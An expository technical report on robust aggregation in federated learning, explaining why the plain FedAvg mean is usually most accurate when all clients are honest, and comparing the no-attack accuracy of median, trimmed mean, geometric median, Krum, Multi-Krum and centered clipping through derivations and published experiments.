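# Federated averaging without attackers: why the plain mean is usually most accurate, and whether robustness must cost accuracy

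## What does the server compute in federated averaging, and what do robust aggregators put in its place?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays where it was produced, such as on phones or in hospitals and banks. Each participant, called a client, computes how the shared model should change to fit its own data, and a central server combines those changes. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the approach. Its motivating examples were models that predict the next word someone will type or the photos they will look at again, where the training data is too private to collect. The paper also introduced federated averaging, or FedAvg, which is still the most common algorithm for federated learning.

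In FedAvg, the server averages the clients' contributions. This usually gives an accurate model when every client is honest, but a single client that sends bad numbers can ruin the model for everyone. Robust aggregators replace the average and limit this damage, though many of them also give a somewhat worse model when nobody is attacking.

### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server holds a model, which for this purpose is just a long vector of weights $w$, and sends it to a random selection of clients. Each of them trains its copy for a while. It takes a small batch of its own examples, computes the gradient (which shows how each weight affects the error on that batch), shifts the weights a little so as to lower the error, and repeats. Then it sends the server an update $u_i$, the difference between the weights it ended with and the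 weights it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, u_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients taking part and $p_i$ is client $i$'s share of the training examples those clients hold. If they all hold equally many, every $p_i$ is $1/n$ and the sum is the plain mean. (McMahan and colleagues had clients return whole models and averaged those. This comes to the same thing, because every client started the round from the same $w$.)

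Phones compute quickly but upload slowly, so FedAvg saves communication by having each client take several local steps per round. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending one gradient at a time. Averaging the weights of separately trained networks doesn't always give a good network. When they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the result was bad, but when the models had started from the same weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model. FedAvg gives clients this shared starting point by restarting them all from a common model in every round.

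### Byzantine clients and clients that merely differ

Work on robust aggregation starts with a problem that McMahan and colleagues set aside, that of clients that send corrupted updates. A Byzantine client is one that may send the server anything. The name comes from a 1982 problem in distributed computing, in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors, but the causes can be innocent. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), one of the founding papers, mentions stalled processes and biases in how the data is distributed across machines. The second cause matters throughout this report because a client with unusual data follows the protocol exactly, yet its update can look like a fault.

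The usual threat model is deliberately pessimistic. Byzantine clients know which aggregator the server uses, see the honest clients' updates and can coordinate their attacks. Blanchard and colleagues used this model, and *ProDiGy* (2025) still does. Researchers assume the server is trustworthy. The only limit on the attackers is that they must make up less than half of the clients, because otherwise the server could not tell which group is honest.

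Let $f$ be the number of Byzantine clients that the server sets its aggregator to tolerate, and $b$ the number actually present. The server chooses $f$ but doesn't know $b$. We are mainly interested in the case where the server guards against attackers but there are none, for example $f = 5$ and $b = 0$.

Both numbers refer to a single round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) applies the tolerance limit to the clients taking part in each round rather than to the whole population, and the difference is large when the server samples few clients. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) consider the extreme case, in which the server samples one client per round. If a share $q$ of all clients is Byzantine, the probability of sampling none of them in $T$ rounds is $(1-q)^T$. When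 a tenth of clients are Byzantine, that probability is about 3 in 100,000 over 100 rounds. An operator who samples clients therefore has a reason to set $f$ above the average number of attackers per round.

Data heterogeneity is the degree to which clients' data, and hence their honest updates, differ from one another. People type in different languages and photograph different things, so in federated learning some heterogeneity is the normal condition. Allouah and colleagues measure it by the smallest $\zeta^2$ that satisfies, for every model $w$,

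$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \left\| \nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F(w) \right\|^2 \le \zeta^2$$

where $H$ is the set of honest clients, $F_i$ is the loss on client $i$'s data and $F$ is the average of those losses. In words, $\zeta^2$ caps how far the honest clients' gradients lie from their common mean, on average and in squared distance. If all clients draw their data from the same source, it is zero, and what remains is the noise that comes from each client seeing only a small batch.

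### Two kinds of accuracy

No-attack accuracy is the test accuracy of the trained model when $b = 0$, whatever $f$ the server has chosen. Accuracy under attack depends on the attack. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing robust aggregators, runs every attack on a list the user supplies, takes the best test accuracy the model reaches during each run, and reports the lowest of these figures. In the paper's example, with ten honest clients, two Byzantine clients and data that differed greatly between clients, one aggregator did well against an attack that hides small distortions within the normal spread of honest updates but did badly against two others.

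Figures for accuracy under attack are better read as upper limits, because the worst case covers only the attacks tested and each run is scored at its best moment, even if the model later collapses. Neither problem affects accuracy measured without an attack.

Test accuracy also misses some damage. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, distinguish untargeted attacks, which lower the model's overall performance, from targeted ones, which spoil its performance on one task and leave the others alone. A model with a weakness planted by a targeted attack can still score well on an ordinary test set.

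### What each aggregator computes

An aggregator is the rule that turns the $n$ updates into one. The formulas below give every client equal weight, as most papers on robust aggregation do.

The mean is

$$\bar u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

The mean is also the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the updates, and it suits the training objective, which is an average over clients. But Blanchard and colleagues proved that the mean can't tolerate even one Byzantine client. With $n$ clients, an attacker who wants the output to be some vector $U$ can send $nU$ minus the sum of everyone else's updates, which makes the mean equal $U$. Fixed unequal weights don't prevent this, because a similar attack works on any weighted sum in which the attacker's weight isn't zero.

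The coordinate-wise median handles each entry of the vector separately:

$$[\mathrm{med}]_k = \mathrm{median}\left([u_1]_k, \dots, [u_n]_k\right)$$

For every weight in the model, the server lines up the clients' values and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean also works entry by entry. It sorts the $n$ values, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest:

$$[\mathrm{trim}]_k = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} u_{(i),k}$$

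where $u_{(i),k}$ is the $i$-th smallest value of entry $k$. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both rules for distributed training. The median is in effect the trimmed mean with the trimming taken as far as it will go.

The trimmed mean removes values from both ends, so it discards honest values even when it removes the attacker's. The ByzFL documentation gives an example in which three honest clients send 1, 4 and 7 in the first entry and one attacker sends a sign-flipped value lower than all of them. With $f = 1$, the rule drops the attacker's value and the honest 7, and returns 2.5, while the mean of the honest values is 4.

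The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\mathrm{GM} = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| z - u_i \right\|$$

The only change from the mean is that the distances are no longer squared, so an update a thousand times farther away pulls no harder than one nearby. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, built a method called RFA on this rule, and many papers use that name for the geometric median itself. The rule withstands corruption of anything less than half the total weight. RFA approximates it through a few rounds of reweighted averaging, at about three times the communication of FedAvg. This lets it run on top of secure aggregation, cryptography that shows the server only the combined result and never a single client's update. (Pillutla and colleagues do assume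 that clients follow the cryptographic protocol, so their guarantee covers arbitrary updates but not arbitrary behaviour.)

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, picks one client's update and discards all the others. An obvious way to pick would be to take the update closest to everyone else's, but two colluding clients can beat that. One sends something enormous, which drags the centre of all the updates far away, and the other sends a vector at the new centre and wins. Krum therefore scores each update only against its nearest neighbours:

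$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \left\| u_i - u_j \right\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{Krum} = u_{i^*} \ \text{ with } \ i^* = \arg\min_i s(i)$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$. The rule returns the update that sits in the tightest crowd. The original proof needs $n > 2f + 2$. Later papers often count one more neighbour, as *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) does, which extends the guarantee to any $f$ below $n/2$ and explains why published formulas for Krum don't quite agree.

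Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest Krum scores:

$$\mathrm{MultiKrum} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in S_m} u_i$$

where $S_m$ is the set of those $m$ updates and $m$ is at most $n-f$. It wastes less of the honest clients' work than Krum does, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, note that practitioners clearly prefer it. Blanchard and colleagues had originally proposed to select, remove and select again, and left open whether taking all $m$ in one go was safe. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved a guarantee for a close variant, and Bareilles and colleagues have since bounded the error of the rule as given here.

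Centered clipping keeps every client but limits how far each can pull. The server starts from a centre $v$, by default its own output from the previous round, and computes

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\left\| u_i - v \right\|}\right)$$

The server counts an update in full if it lies within distance $\tau$ of the centre. If the update lies farther away, the server shortens its difference from the centre to length $\tau$ and keeps the direction, so each client shifts the result from the centre by at most $\tau/n$. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proposed the rule in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* and use a single pass by default. Their proof covers Byzantine shares of up to a tenth, and they did not try to tighten its constants.

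These rules differ in which settings the server's operator must supply. The trimmed mean and Krum need $f$, and Multi-Krum also needs $m$. In the federated-learning library Flower, the Multi-Krum code has the user enter the number of malicious nodes, which the user is unlikely to know (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*). Centered clipping needs a radius $\tau$ instead of $f$, and in Karimireddy and colleagues' theory the right radius depends on the spread of the updates. In their image-classification test, however, radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 all gave good accuracy, so the exact choice may matter less than the theory suggests. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median need no settings.

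The two medians have no setting to choose, which is convenient, but it also means they guard against nearly half the clients even when no one is attacking. The trimmed mean becomes the plain mean when $f = 0$, as does Multi-Krum when $f = 0$ and $m = n$, and centered clipping when $\tau$ exceeds every distance from the centre.

### Five clients, one of them far out

Suppose the model has a single weight and five clients send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The mean is 4. The median is 3, and so is the trimmed mean with one value cut at each end. If the last client sends 1,000 instead of 10, the mean rises to 202, while the median and trimmed mean stay at 3.

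The other aggregators fit on the same five numbers. For centered clipping, let the centre be 3 and take one pass.

| Aggregator | Setting | Output when the fifth client sends 10 | Output when it sends 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 4 | 202 |
| Median | none | 3 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | $f = 1$ | 3 | 3 |
| Geometric median | none | 3 | 3 |
| Krum | $f = 1$ | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-Krum | $f = 1$, $m = 4$ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
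| Centered clipping | $\tau = 2$ | 3 | 3 |
| Centered clipping | $\tau = 10$ | 4 | 4.6 |

(For Krum, the updates 2 and 3 tie for the lowest score, and Blanchard and colleagues break ties in favour of the client with the lower number. With a single weight, the geometric median and the ordinary median are the same thing.)

The second column of outputs is the argument for robustness. The outputs in the first column are harder to judge, because their accuracy depends on whether the fifth client is honest, and the server receives the same five numbers either way. The natural measure of accuracy is the aggregation error, the distance between the aggregator's output and the mean of the honest updates. If the fifth client was lying when it sent 10, the honest mean is 2.5. Multi-Krum then has no error, the median and the trimmed mean are off by 0.5, and the plain mean is off by 1.5. If the fifth client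 was honest and simply has unusual data, the honest mean is 4. The plain mean then has no error, while the median and the trimmed mean are off by 1, Multi-Krum by 1.5 and Krum by 2.

Centered clipping with the wide radius limits the effect of extreme values, returning 4 when the client sends 10 and only 4.6 when the client sends 1,000. But it is no better than the mean against an attacker who sends moderate values, because it returns 4 for the 10 whether or not the client is honest.

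An error of 1 in one round doesn't determine how good the final model will be. Errors in random directions can cancel out over hundreds of rounds, but if an aggregator ignores the same unusual clients every time, the model may never learn from their data. A small worst-case error also isn't worth much by itself. Yin and colleagues remark that a server that always outputs zero is perfectly immune to Byzantine clients but learns nothing. The remaining questions are how much accuracy robust aggregators lose when nobody attacks, and whether they have to lose any.

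## Why is the plain average hard to beat when every client is honest?

In federated learning the training objective is itself an average. If $F_i(w)$ is the loss of model $w$ on client $i$'s data and $p_i$ is that client's share of the examples, training tries to minimise

$$F(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, F_i(w)$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

$$\nabla F(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, \nabla F_i(w)$$

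Suppose each client takes a single gradient step of size $\eta$ on all of its data. Its update is $u_i = -\eta \nabla F_i(w)$, and the weighted mean of the updates is $-\eta \nabla F(w)$. McMahan and colleagues started from this identity when they designed FedAvg. Because of it, the server takes exactly the step it would take if it held all the data, however much the clients differ. If the server samples clients at random, the step becomes noisy but is still right on average.

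The weights in the average have to match the objective. When clients hold different amounts of data, the equally weighted mean is the gradient of a different objective, in which a client with ten photos counts as much as a client with ten thousand. From here on, all clients hold the same amount of data unless stated otherwise, so the plain mean is the right one.

The median, Krum and the geometric median follow other directions, and the difference is easiest to see by asking where training stops. Averaging stops when the clients' gradients add up to zero, which is also the condition for a minimum of $F$. The coordinate-wise median stops when the middle value of every entry is zero, whatever the size of the values on either side. Krum stops when the one client it selects has a zero gradient, so it ends at a model that suits that client. For the geometric median the condition is (as long as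 no single gradient is exactly zero)

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\nabla F_i(w)}{\left\| \nabla F_i(w) \right\|} = 0$$

The geometric median is the point from which the directions to the clients' gradients cancel out, however far away each gradient is. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), an early paper on the rule, therefore describes it as a centre based on majority vote.

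### Five honest clients with different optima

Let the model be a single number $x$, and let client $i$ have the loss $F_i(x) = (x - a_i)^2/2$ with $a = 1, 2, 3, 4, 10$. These are the five numbers from the earlier example, but now all five clients are honest, and $a_i$ is the model that suits client $i$ best. Client $i$'s gradient is $x - a_i$, so the mean of the gradients is $x - 4$ and their median is $x - 3$. The server therefore moves $x$ to 4 if it uses the mean and to 3 if it uses the median.

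The objective works out as

$$F(x) = \frac{(x-4)^2}{2} + 5$$

which is 5 at $x = 4$ and 5.5 at $x = 3$. The median costs an extra loss of 0.5, and neither longer training nor smaller steps will remove it. At $x = 3$ the gradients are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −7. The middle one is zero, so the server stops moving, although the mean is −1 and a larger $x$ would lower the objective.

With the same settings as before, the other aggregators end at the values they returned for these five numbers when the fifth client sent 10. The extra loss is 1.125 for Multi-Krum and 2 for Krum. Centered clipping with the wide radius has no extra loss, because near the optimum none of the gradients is long enough to clip.

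Moving from the mean, 4, to the median, 3, lowers the loss of the first three clients by 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. It raises the fourth client's loss by 0.5 and the fifth's by 6.5. Most clients are therefore better off with the median, and the average loss rises only because the fifth client's increase is larger than the others' combined decrease. Someone who cared about the typical client might prefer the median. The mean is the best rule when the objective is the sum of all clients' losses, as it normally is in federated learning.

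If training starts at $x = 100$, the mean gradient is 96 and the median gradient is 97, so the two servers make nearly identical progress for a long while. The difference shows up only near the end, when the clients' gradients have started to cancel and what remains is mostly the disagreement between them. The server that takes the median then passes $x = 4$ and continues to $x = 3$, and the loss rises from about 5 to 5.5.

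### Bias and extra variance

A robust aggregator can lose accuracy through bias or extra variance. Bias is a systematic pull away from the mean in the same direction round after round. Extra variance arises because the rule discards honest information, so its output fluctuates more than the mean does. Unlike bias, these fluctuations tend to cancel over many rounds, and a later section covers their effect on accuracy. The example above has no randomness, so the whole loss is bias.

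*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) uses the term "robustness tax" for the persistent loss of accuracy from discarding differences between honest clients.

Honest updates can differ without causing bias. If the values in some entry of the updates are symmetric around their mean, the median and the mean agree, apart from random fluctuation, however widely the values are spread. Bias requires some asymmetry. The paper by Karimireddy and colleagues that introduced centered clipping gives examples of how bias arises without any attacker.

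The cleanest example is a skewed distribution. Let the clients' values come from the density

$$p(x) = 3x^{-4} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1$$

Most values lie close to 1, and a thin tail stretches far to the right. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is only 0.75. A value exceeds $m$ with probability $m^{-3}$, so the median is $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26. With 100 clients, the average of their values typically misses 1.5 by about 0.09, and the error keeps shrinking as more clients join. The median of their values instead approaches 1.26, which is 0.24 below the mean.

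The trimmed mean falls in between. With many clients, cutting a tenth of the values at each end of this distribution gives about 1.34, and cutting a hundredth gives about 1.45. To guard against more attackers, the server has to cut more of the tail, even though honest clients sent those values.

### Clients that fall into groups

The median and Krum can have a much larger error when updates are clustered. Suppose an odd number of clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected value is 0, and the mean of many updates will be close to it. But the median and Krum each return one of the values that clients sent, either +1 or −1, so they are off by 1 no matter how many clients there are.

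In Karimireddy and colleagues' original setup, the values are drawn afresh each round, so the only problem is extra variance. The output is +1 about half the time and −1 the other half, and the errors cancel over the rounds. If the clients keep their values, the error becomes a bias. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) consider this case in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, where every client permanently holds +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. With 51 clients holding −1 and 50 holding +1, the mean is about −0.01, but the median and the geometric median are both −1 in every round. A majority of one client decides the result, and the data of the 50 clients holding +1 has no effect on the model.

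They argue that no single client represents the whole when clients' data differ. Krum still selects one client as representative. In this example, the right answer lies in the empty gap between two groups of clients.

Karimireddy and colleagues (2021) showed a similar effect with real images. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and made it unbalanced, so that one digit supplied about half of the examples, the next a quarter, and so on. They shuffled the examples and divided them equally among 16 clients, each of which computed its gradient from one image at a time. Images tend to give similar gradients only when they show the same digit, so in most rounds the gradients near the middle came from the two most common digits. Training with the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median stopped at about 75% accuracy because the model learned only those two digits, which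 made up about 75% of the data. The trimmed mean and centered clipping were not limited in this way, because they still used some of the gradients from rare digits.

In that experiment all clients drew from the same pool, so the groups are easy to remove. If each client computes its gradient from a large batch, every batch contains a mixture of digits and the clients' gradients become similar. Larger batches don't help when the clients' own data differ. As Karimireddy and colleagues (2020) point out, a client that has only sevens will send a gradient for sevens however many of them it uses. This case is more relevant because federated learning usually involves such clients.

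### Theorem I: failure with any number of clients

Karimireddy and colleagues (2021) prove in their Theorem I that, on some simple convex problems with gradient noise of bounded variance, ordinary distributed training with the mean converges to the optimum while the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not. This holds for any number of clients, even if none is Byzantine.

The skewed density shows how this can happen for the two medians. Suppose every client draws a fresh value $a$ from it in each round and sends the gradient $x - a$. The objective is the expected value of $(x-a)^2/2$, which is smallest at $x = 1.5$. With small enough steps, averaging reaches 1.5, but with many clients the median settles near 1.26. The clients here are statistically identical, so skewed noise alone is enough to cause bias. Differences between clients make bias more likely and often larger.

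The theorem proves that bad problems exist, but not that most problems are bad or that the damage is large. In the skewed example, the median raises the loss by only about 0.03 above the lowest possible value of 0.375. Karimireddy and colleagues think these aggregators may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly symmetric, but they advise caution with small batches, unbalanced data and language tasks. The trimmed mean is not among the rules named in the theorem.

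They also explain that this basic weakness attracted little attention because researchers in robust statistics had traditionally judged an estimator by how many corrupted values it can tolerate before its output becomes infinite. An estimator that passes this test can still be inaccurate on clean data.

There is a limit to how large the bias can be. For a single number, the distance between the mean $\bar a$ and the median $m$ satisfies

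$$|\bar a - m| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - m| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - \bar a| \;\le\; \sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the clients' values. The middle step holds because the median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the values. The clients with +1 and −1 come very close to this limit, with a standard deviation of about 1 and an error of 0.99. In the example with five clients the standard deviation is about 3.2 and the error only 1. *Fixing by Mixing* contains a bound of the same kind for the geometric median in any number of dimensions. Bias therefore shrinks as the clients' updates come to agree, and it vanishes if they are identical.

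### What the gap between median and mean does to training

A second analysis, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*, follows the gap through a whole training run. Let $m_t$ be the expected median of the clients' gradients in round $t$, and let $\Delta_t = \nabla F(w_t) - m_t$ be its distance from the true gradient. For a server that takes the median and chooses a suitable step size, they proved a bound of the form

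$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left\| \nabla F(w_t) \right\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{C}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[ \left\| \Delta_t \right\|^2 + \left\| m_t \right\| \left\| \Delta_t \right\| \right]$$

The left side measures how far training is from a point where the objective is flat, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem. The first term on the right goes to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, but the second term remains unless the median and the mean agree.

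An upper bound alone does not prove that a method fails, because a better proof might remove the second term. Chen and colleagues ruled this out with an example of three clients whose losses have their minima at 0, 1 and 5. The median takes the model to 1, but the optimum is 2. The model stays at 1, where the true gradient has size 1, however long training continues.

The same paper found this bias in signSGD with majority vote, which many people use to save bandwidth. Each client sends only the sign of each entry of its gradient, and the server moves each weight in the direction that most clients report. Chen and colleagues proved that with an odd number of clients and a nonzero median, this direction is the sign of the median. So signSGD also drives the median gradient towards zero, and on the three-client problem it ends at the same wrong point. The bias comes from counting the clients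 on each side without regard to how far out they are.

Their remedy is to have each client add random noise to its gradient, from a symmetric distribution with a single peak. If $s$ is the scale of the noise, the expected median then differs from the mean by an amount of order

$$\frac{\max_{i,j} |u_i - u_j|^2}{s}$$

in each entry, so more noise means less bias. Without noise, a client's value counts only as above or below the middle. With enough noise, a client that lies twice as far out lands on its own side of the middle correspondingly more often, so distance begins to count, as it does in the mean.

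But noise of scale $s$ also gives the median a variance of order $s^2$ and may weaken its protection against attackers. When Byzantine clients all send extreme values on one side, they shift the median to a neighbouring honest value. Noise pushes the honest values farther apart, which makes this shift larger. Chen and colleagues use this intuitive argument, without a proof, to suggest that there may be a trade-off between robustness and performance when there are no Byzantine clients.

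Large neural networks can avoid some of this. If one model fits every client's data perfectly, every client's gradient is zero there, so the mean, the median and Krum all stop at that model. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason why moderate noise usually suffices in practice, but it isn't reliable. When they trained a small two-layer network on MNIST across ten machines, each holding only one or two of the digits, signSGD without added noise reached very poor accuracy on both training and test data.

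### Many local steps, and test accuracy

The mean matches the objective when each client takes a single gradient step, but clients in FedAvg usually take many. After the first local step, a client computes its next gradient at its own changed weights, so the update it sends is no longer its gradient at the shared model, and averaging can itself introduce bias. Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, calculated this bias for quadratic losses. It is zero with one local step, but with two or more, averaging can settle away from the true minimum if the clients' losses differ in curvature (how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move).

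Suppose two clients have losses $x^2/2$ and $4(x-1)^2/2$. The second loss curves four times as strongly, so the minimum of their average is at 0.8. If each client takes ten local steps of size 0.1 per round, the second gets almost all the way to its optimum at 1, while the first moves about two thirds of the way to 0. Averaging their updates round after round then settles at about 0.60. If clients trained to completion in every round, the result would be 0.5, halfway between their optima. This is a form of client drift, and *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) cites a series of papers that found such a bias in FedAvg. The five clients with optima at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 all have the same curvature, so averaging still converges to 4 however many local steps they take.

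In neural networks, the updates clients send can differ greatly from their gradients. Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photos in ten categories, with 20 honest clients that held different mixtures of categories. Each client made one pass through its data per round, about 62 steps on average. They compared each update with that client's true gradient by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The median cosine was 0.85 in the first round and 0.28 in the sixtieth. By then the mean of the updates only roughly approximates the gradient of the objective, so a rule that departs from the mean need not do worse.

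A lower training loss also doesn't guarantee higher test accuracy. In the same experiment, Gwardys and colleagues replaced the data-weighted mean with UPGrad, a rule that adjusts the direction of the step so that no client's loss should rise, judging by the updates the clients sent. They kept the step length the same. Test accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.5%, and UPGrad was more accurate in 14 of 15 repetitions. The gain almost disappeared when only half of the clients took part in each round.

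They then tried giving all clients equal weight. The clients held very unequal amounts of data, so by the argument at the start of this section this is the wrong mean for the training objective, but it still matched UPGrad's gain. An advantage of less than one percentage point in one setting is small, and an equally weighted mean still uses every client's update, so the result doesn't support discarding honest clients. But it does mean that the data-weighted average, though exactly right for the training objective, isn't always the most accurate on the test set.

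## How much accuracy do robust aggregators lose in experiments without an attack?

When clients hold similar data, most robust aggregators finish within about 1 percentage point of the plain mean's accuracy. Krum is the exception and lost 7 points in one test. When clients' data differ, the standard rules lose anywhere from about 2 points to more than 40, though centered clipping has matched the mean.

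The bucketing paper by Karimireddy and colleagues shows the contrast within one experiment. They trained a small image classifier on MNIST's handwritten digits with 20 clients (the appendix lists 24) and no attackers. They kept fewer examples of each successive digit, so the most common digit had about 500 times as many examples as the rarest. In one version, every client drew its examples from the same mixture of digits. In the other, they sorted the examples by digit and split the list equally among the clients, so most clients held a single digit. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the spread over three runs.

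| Aggregator | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79 ± 0.10 | 98.75 ± 0.02 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 ± 0.08 | 82.60 ± 0.84 |
| Krum | 97.95 ± 0.25 | 89.90 ± 4.75 |
| Median | 97.72 ± 0.22 | 80.36 ± 0.05 |

Sorting the data made almost no difference to the mean, but it cost Krum 8 points, the geometric median 16 and the median 17.

These low scores still overstate how well the models recognised digits, because Karimireddy and colleagues gave the test set the same imbalance as the training data. Each digit was about half as common as the one before, so the most common digit made up 50% of the data, the top two 75% and the top three 87%. A model that recognised only the top three digits would therefore score 87%, which is more than either median reached. The researchers conclude that the models had learned only the two or three most common digits. On a test set with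 equal numbers of each digit, a model that recognised only three would score about 30%.

About half of the clients held only the most common digit, and another quarter held only the second most common. One or two clients held all the examples of the six rarest digits, and their updates were outliers under any rule that favours the middle value or the densest group.

Krum's lead over the two medians is uncertain because Krum's accuracy varied widely between runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Karimireddy and colleagues say that the median often beats Krum in practice and that the geometric median beats both.

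When clients had similar data, the model trained with the median misclassified 2.28% of the test images, nearly twice the 1.21% for the mean. The differences in accuracy look negligible partly because digits are easy to classify.

### Similar data and harder images

Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) tested more rules on harder images in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*. They divided the image collections CIFAR-10, MNIST, and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) evenly and at random among ten clients and trained for 50 rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent over three runs without an attack.

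| Aggregator | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67.31 ± 0.42 | 89.23 ± 0.20 | 98.43 ± 0.04 |
| Multi-Krum | 66.64 ± 0.40 | 89.14 ± 0.14 | 98.48 ± 0.06 |
| Median | 66.37 ± 0.64 | 89.05 ± 0.13 | 98.44 ± 0.04 |
| Trimmed mean | 66.35 ± 0.55 | 89.23 ± 0.10 | 98.44 ± 0.05 |
| Krum | 60.31 ± 0.23 | 86.20 ± 0.18 | 97.57 ± 0.06 |

On the two easier collections, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean practically tied with the mean. On CIFAR-10 they trailed it by 0.7 to 1.0 points, and even that could be chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the mean and the median is

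$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42^2 + 0.64^2}{3}} \approx 0.44$$

points, so the gap of 0.94 is about 2.1 standard errors. With three runs on each side, a gap has to reach about 2.8 standard errors to pass the usual 5% test of significance. None of the three rules gets there. All three did score below the mean, which makes a small loss plausible, but each comparison uses the same three runs of the mean, so they aren't independent evidence.

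Krum was less accurate than the mean by 7.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.9 on MNIST, which is far too much to be chance. The gap in points was larger on the harder tasks, but the relative increase in mistakes was smaller. Krum made 21% more mistakes than the mean on CIFAR-10, 28% more on Fashion-MNIST and 55% more on MNIST. Comparing gaps in percentage points across tasks therefore requires knowing the mean's accuracy on each.

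Kritharakis and colleagues attribute Krum's loss to its use of a single client's update. Multi-Krum, which averages several, recovered 6.3 of the 7 points that Krum lost on CIFAR-10. They set Multi-Krum to keep as many updates as there were honest clients, which was five in the attacked runs. If they used the same setting without an attack, Multi-Krum left out half of the clients in every round and still came close to the mean's accuracy. When clients hold similar data, a server can apparently discard many honest updates with little loss of accuracy.

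### Clients with different data

Sorting examples by class is an extreme way to make clients differ. A common and milder recipe draws each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter, $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small, a few classes dominate each client's data, and when it is large, all clients have nearly the same mix. With ten classes, the average probability that two random examples from one client belong to the same class is

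$$\frac{\alpha + 1}{10\alpha + 1}$$

This is 0.10 for very large $\alpha$, 0.19 for $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.25 for $\alpha = 0.5$. For a client with a single class it would be 1. (Some researchers instead divide each class among the clients at random, and then the formula doesn't hold exactly.)

*Can Quantum Federated Learning Withstand Circuit-Level Backdoors?* (Mathur, Ruknuddin and Gupta, 2026) is mainly about attacks on quantum circuits, but it also reports accuracy without an attack, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The experiments had 20 clients and $\alpha = 0.9$, and the models combined a small quantum circuit, simulated on ordinary computers, with a conventional classifier. The plain mean scored 92.65% on MNIST and 70.15% on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum scored 85.00% and 67.82%, and Krum scored 48.13% and 32.56%.

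Krum therefore lost 44.5 points on MNIST in the quantum experiment, against 9 in the bucketing experiment, even though the quantum experiment's clients had much more similar data. One reason may be the bucketing paper's unbalanced test set, which favoured models that recognised only the common digits. The number of local steps may matter more. In the bucketing experiment, each client sent a gradient from one batch, so a poor choice by Krum moved the model only slightly. In the quantum experiment, each client first trained on all of its data. If the server applies the chosen update in full, the shared model after each round is one client's model, fitted to that client's mix of digits.

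The quantum circuits may also have contributed to the loss. Kritharakis and colleagues' small conventional network reached 98% on MNIST with the plain mean, so 92.65% is a low baseline. I would therefore not expect a 44-point loss in a conventional network, but the direction agrees with the other evidence. Multi-Krum, which tied with the mean on MNIST when clients had similar data, trailed it by almost 8 points here.

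*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) reports tests of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 17 clients, $\alpha = 0.5$ and batches of four images. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median were each tested with and without momentum, in which a client sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. Momentum improved the results in every scenario, but they still fell short of the baseline, including when nobody attacked.

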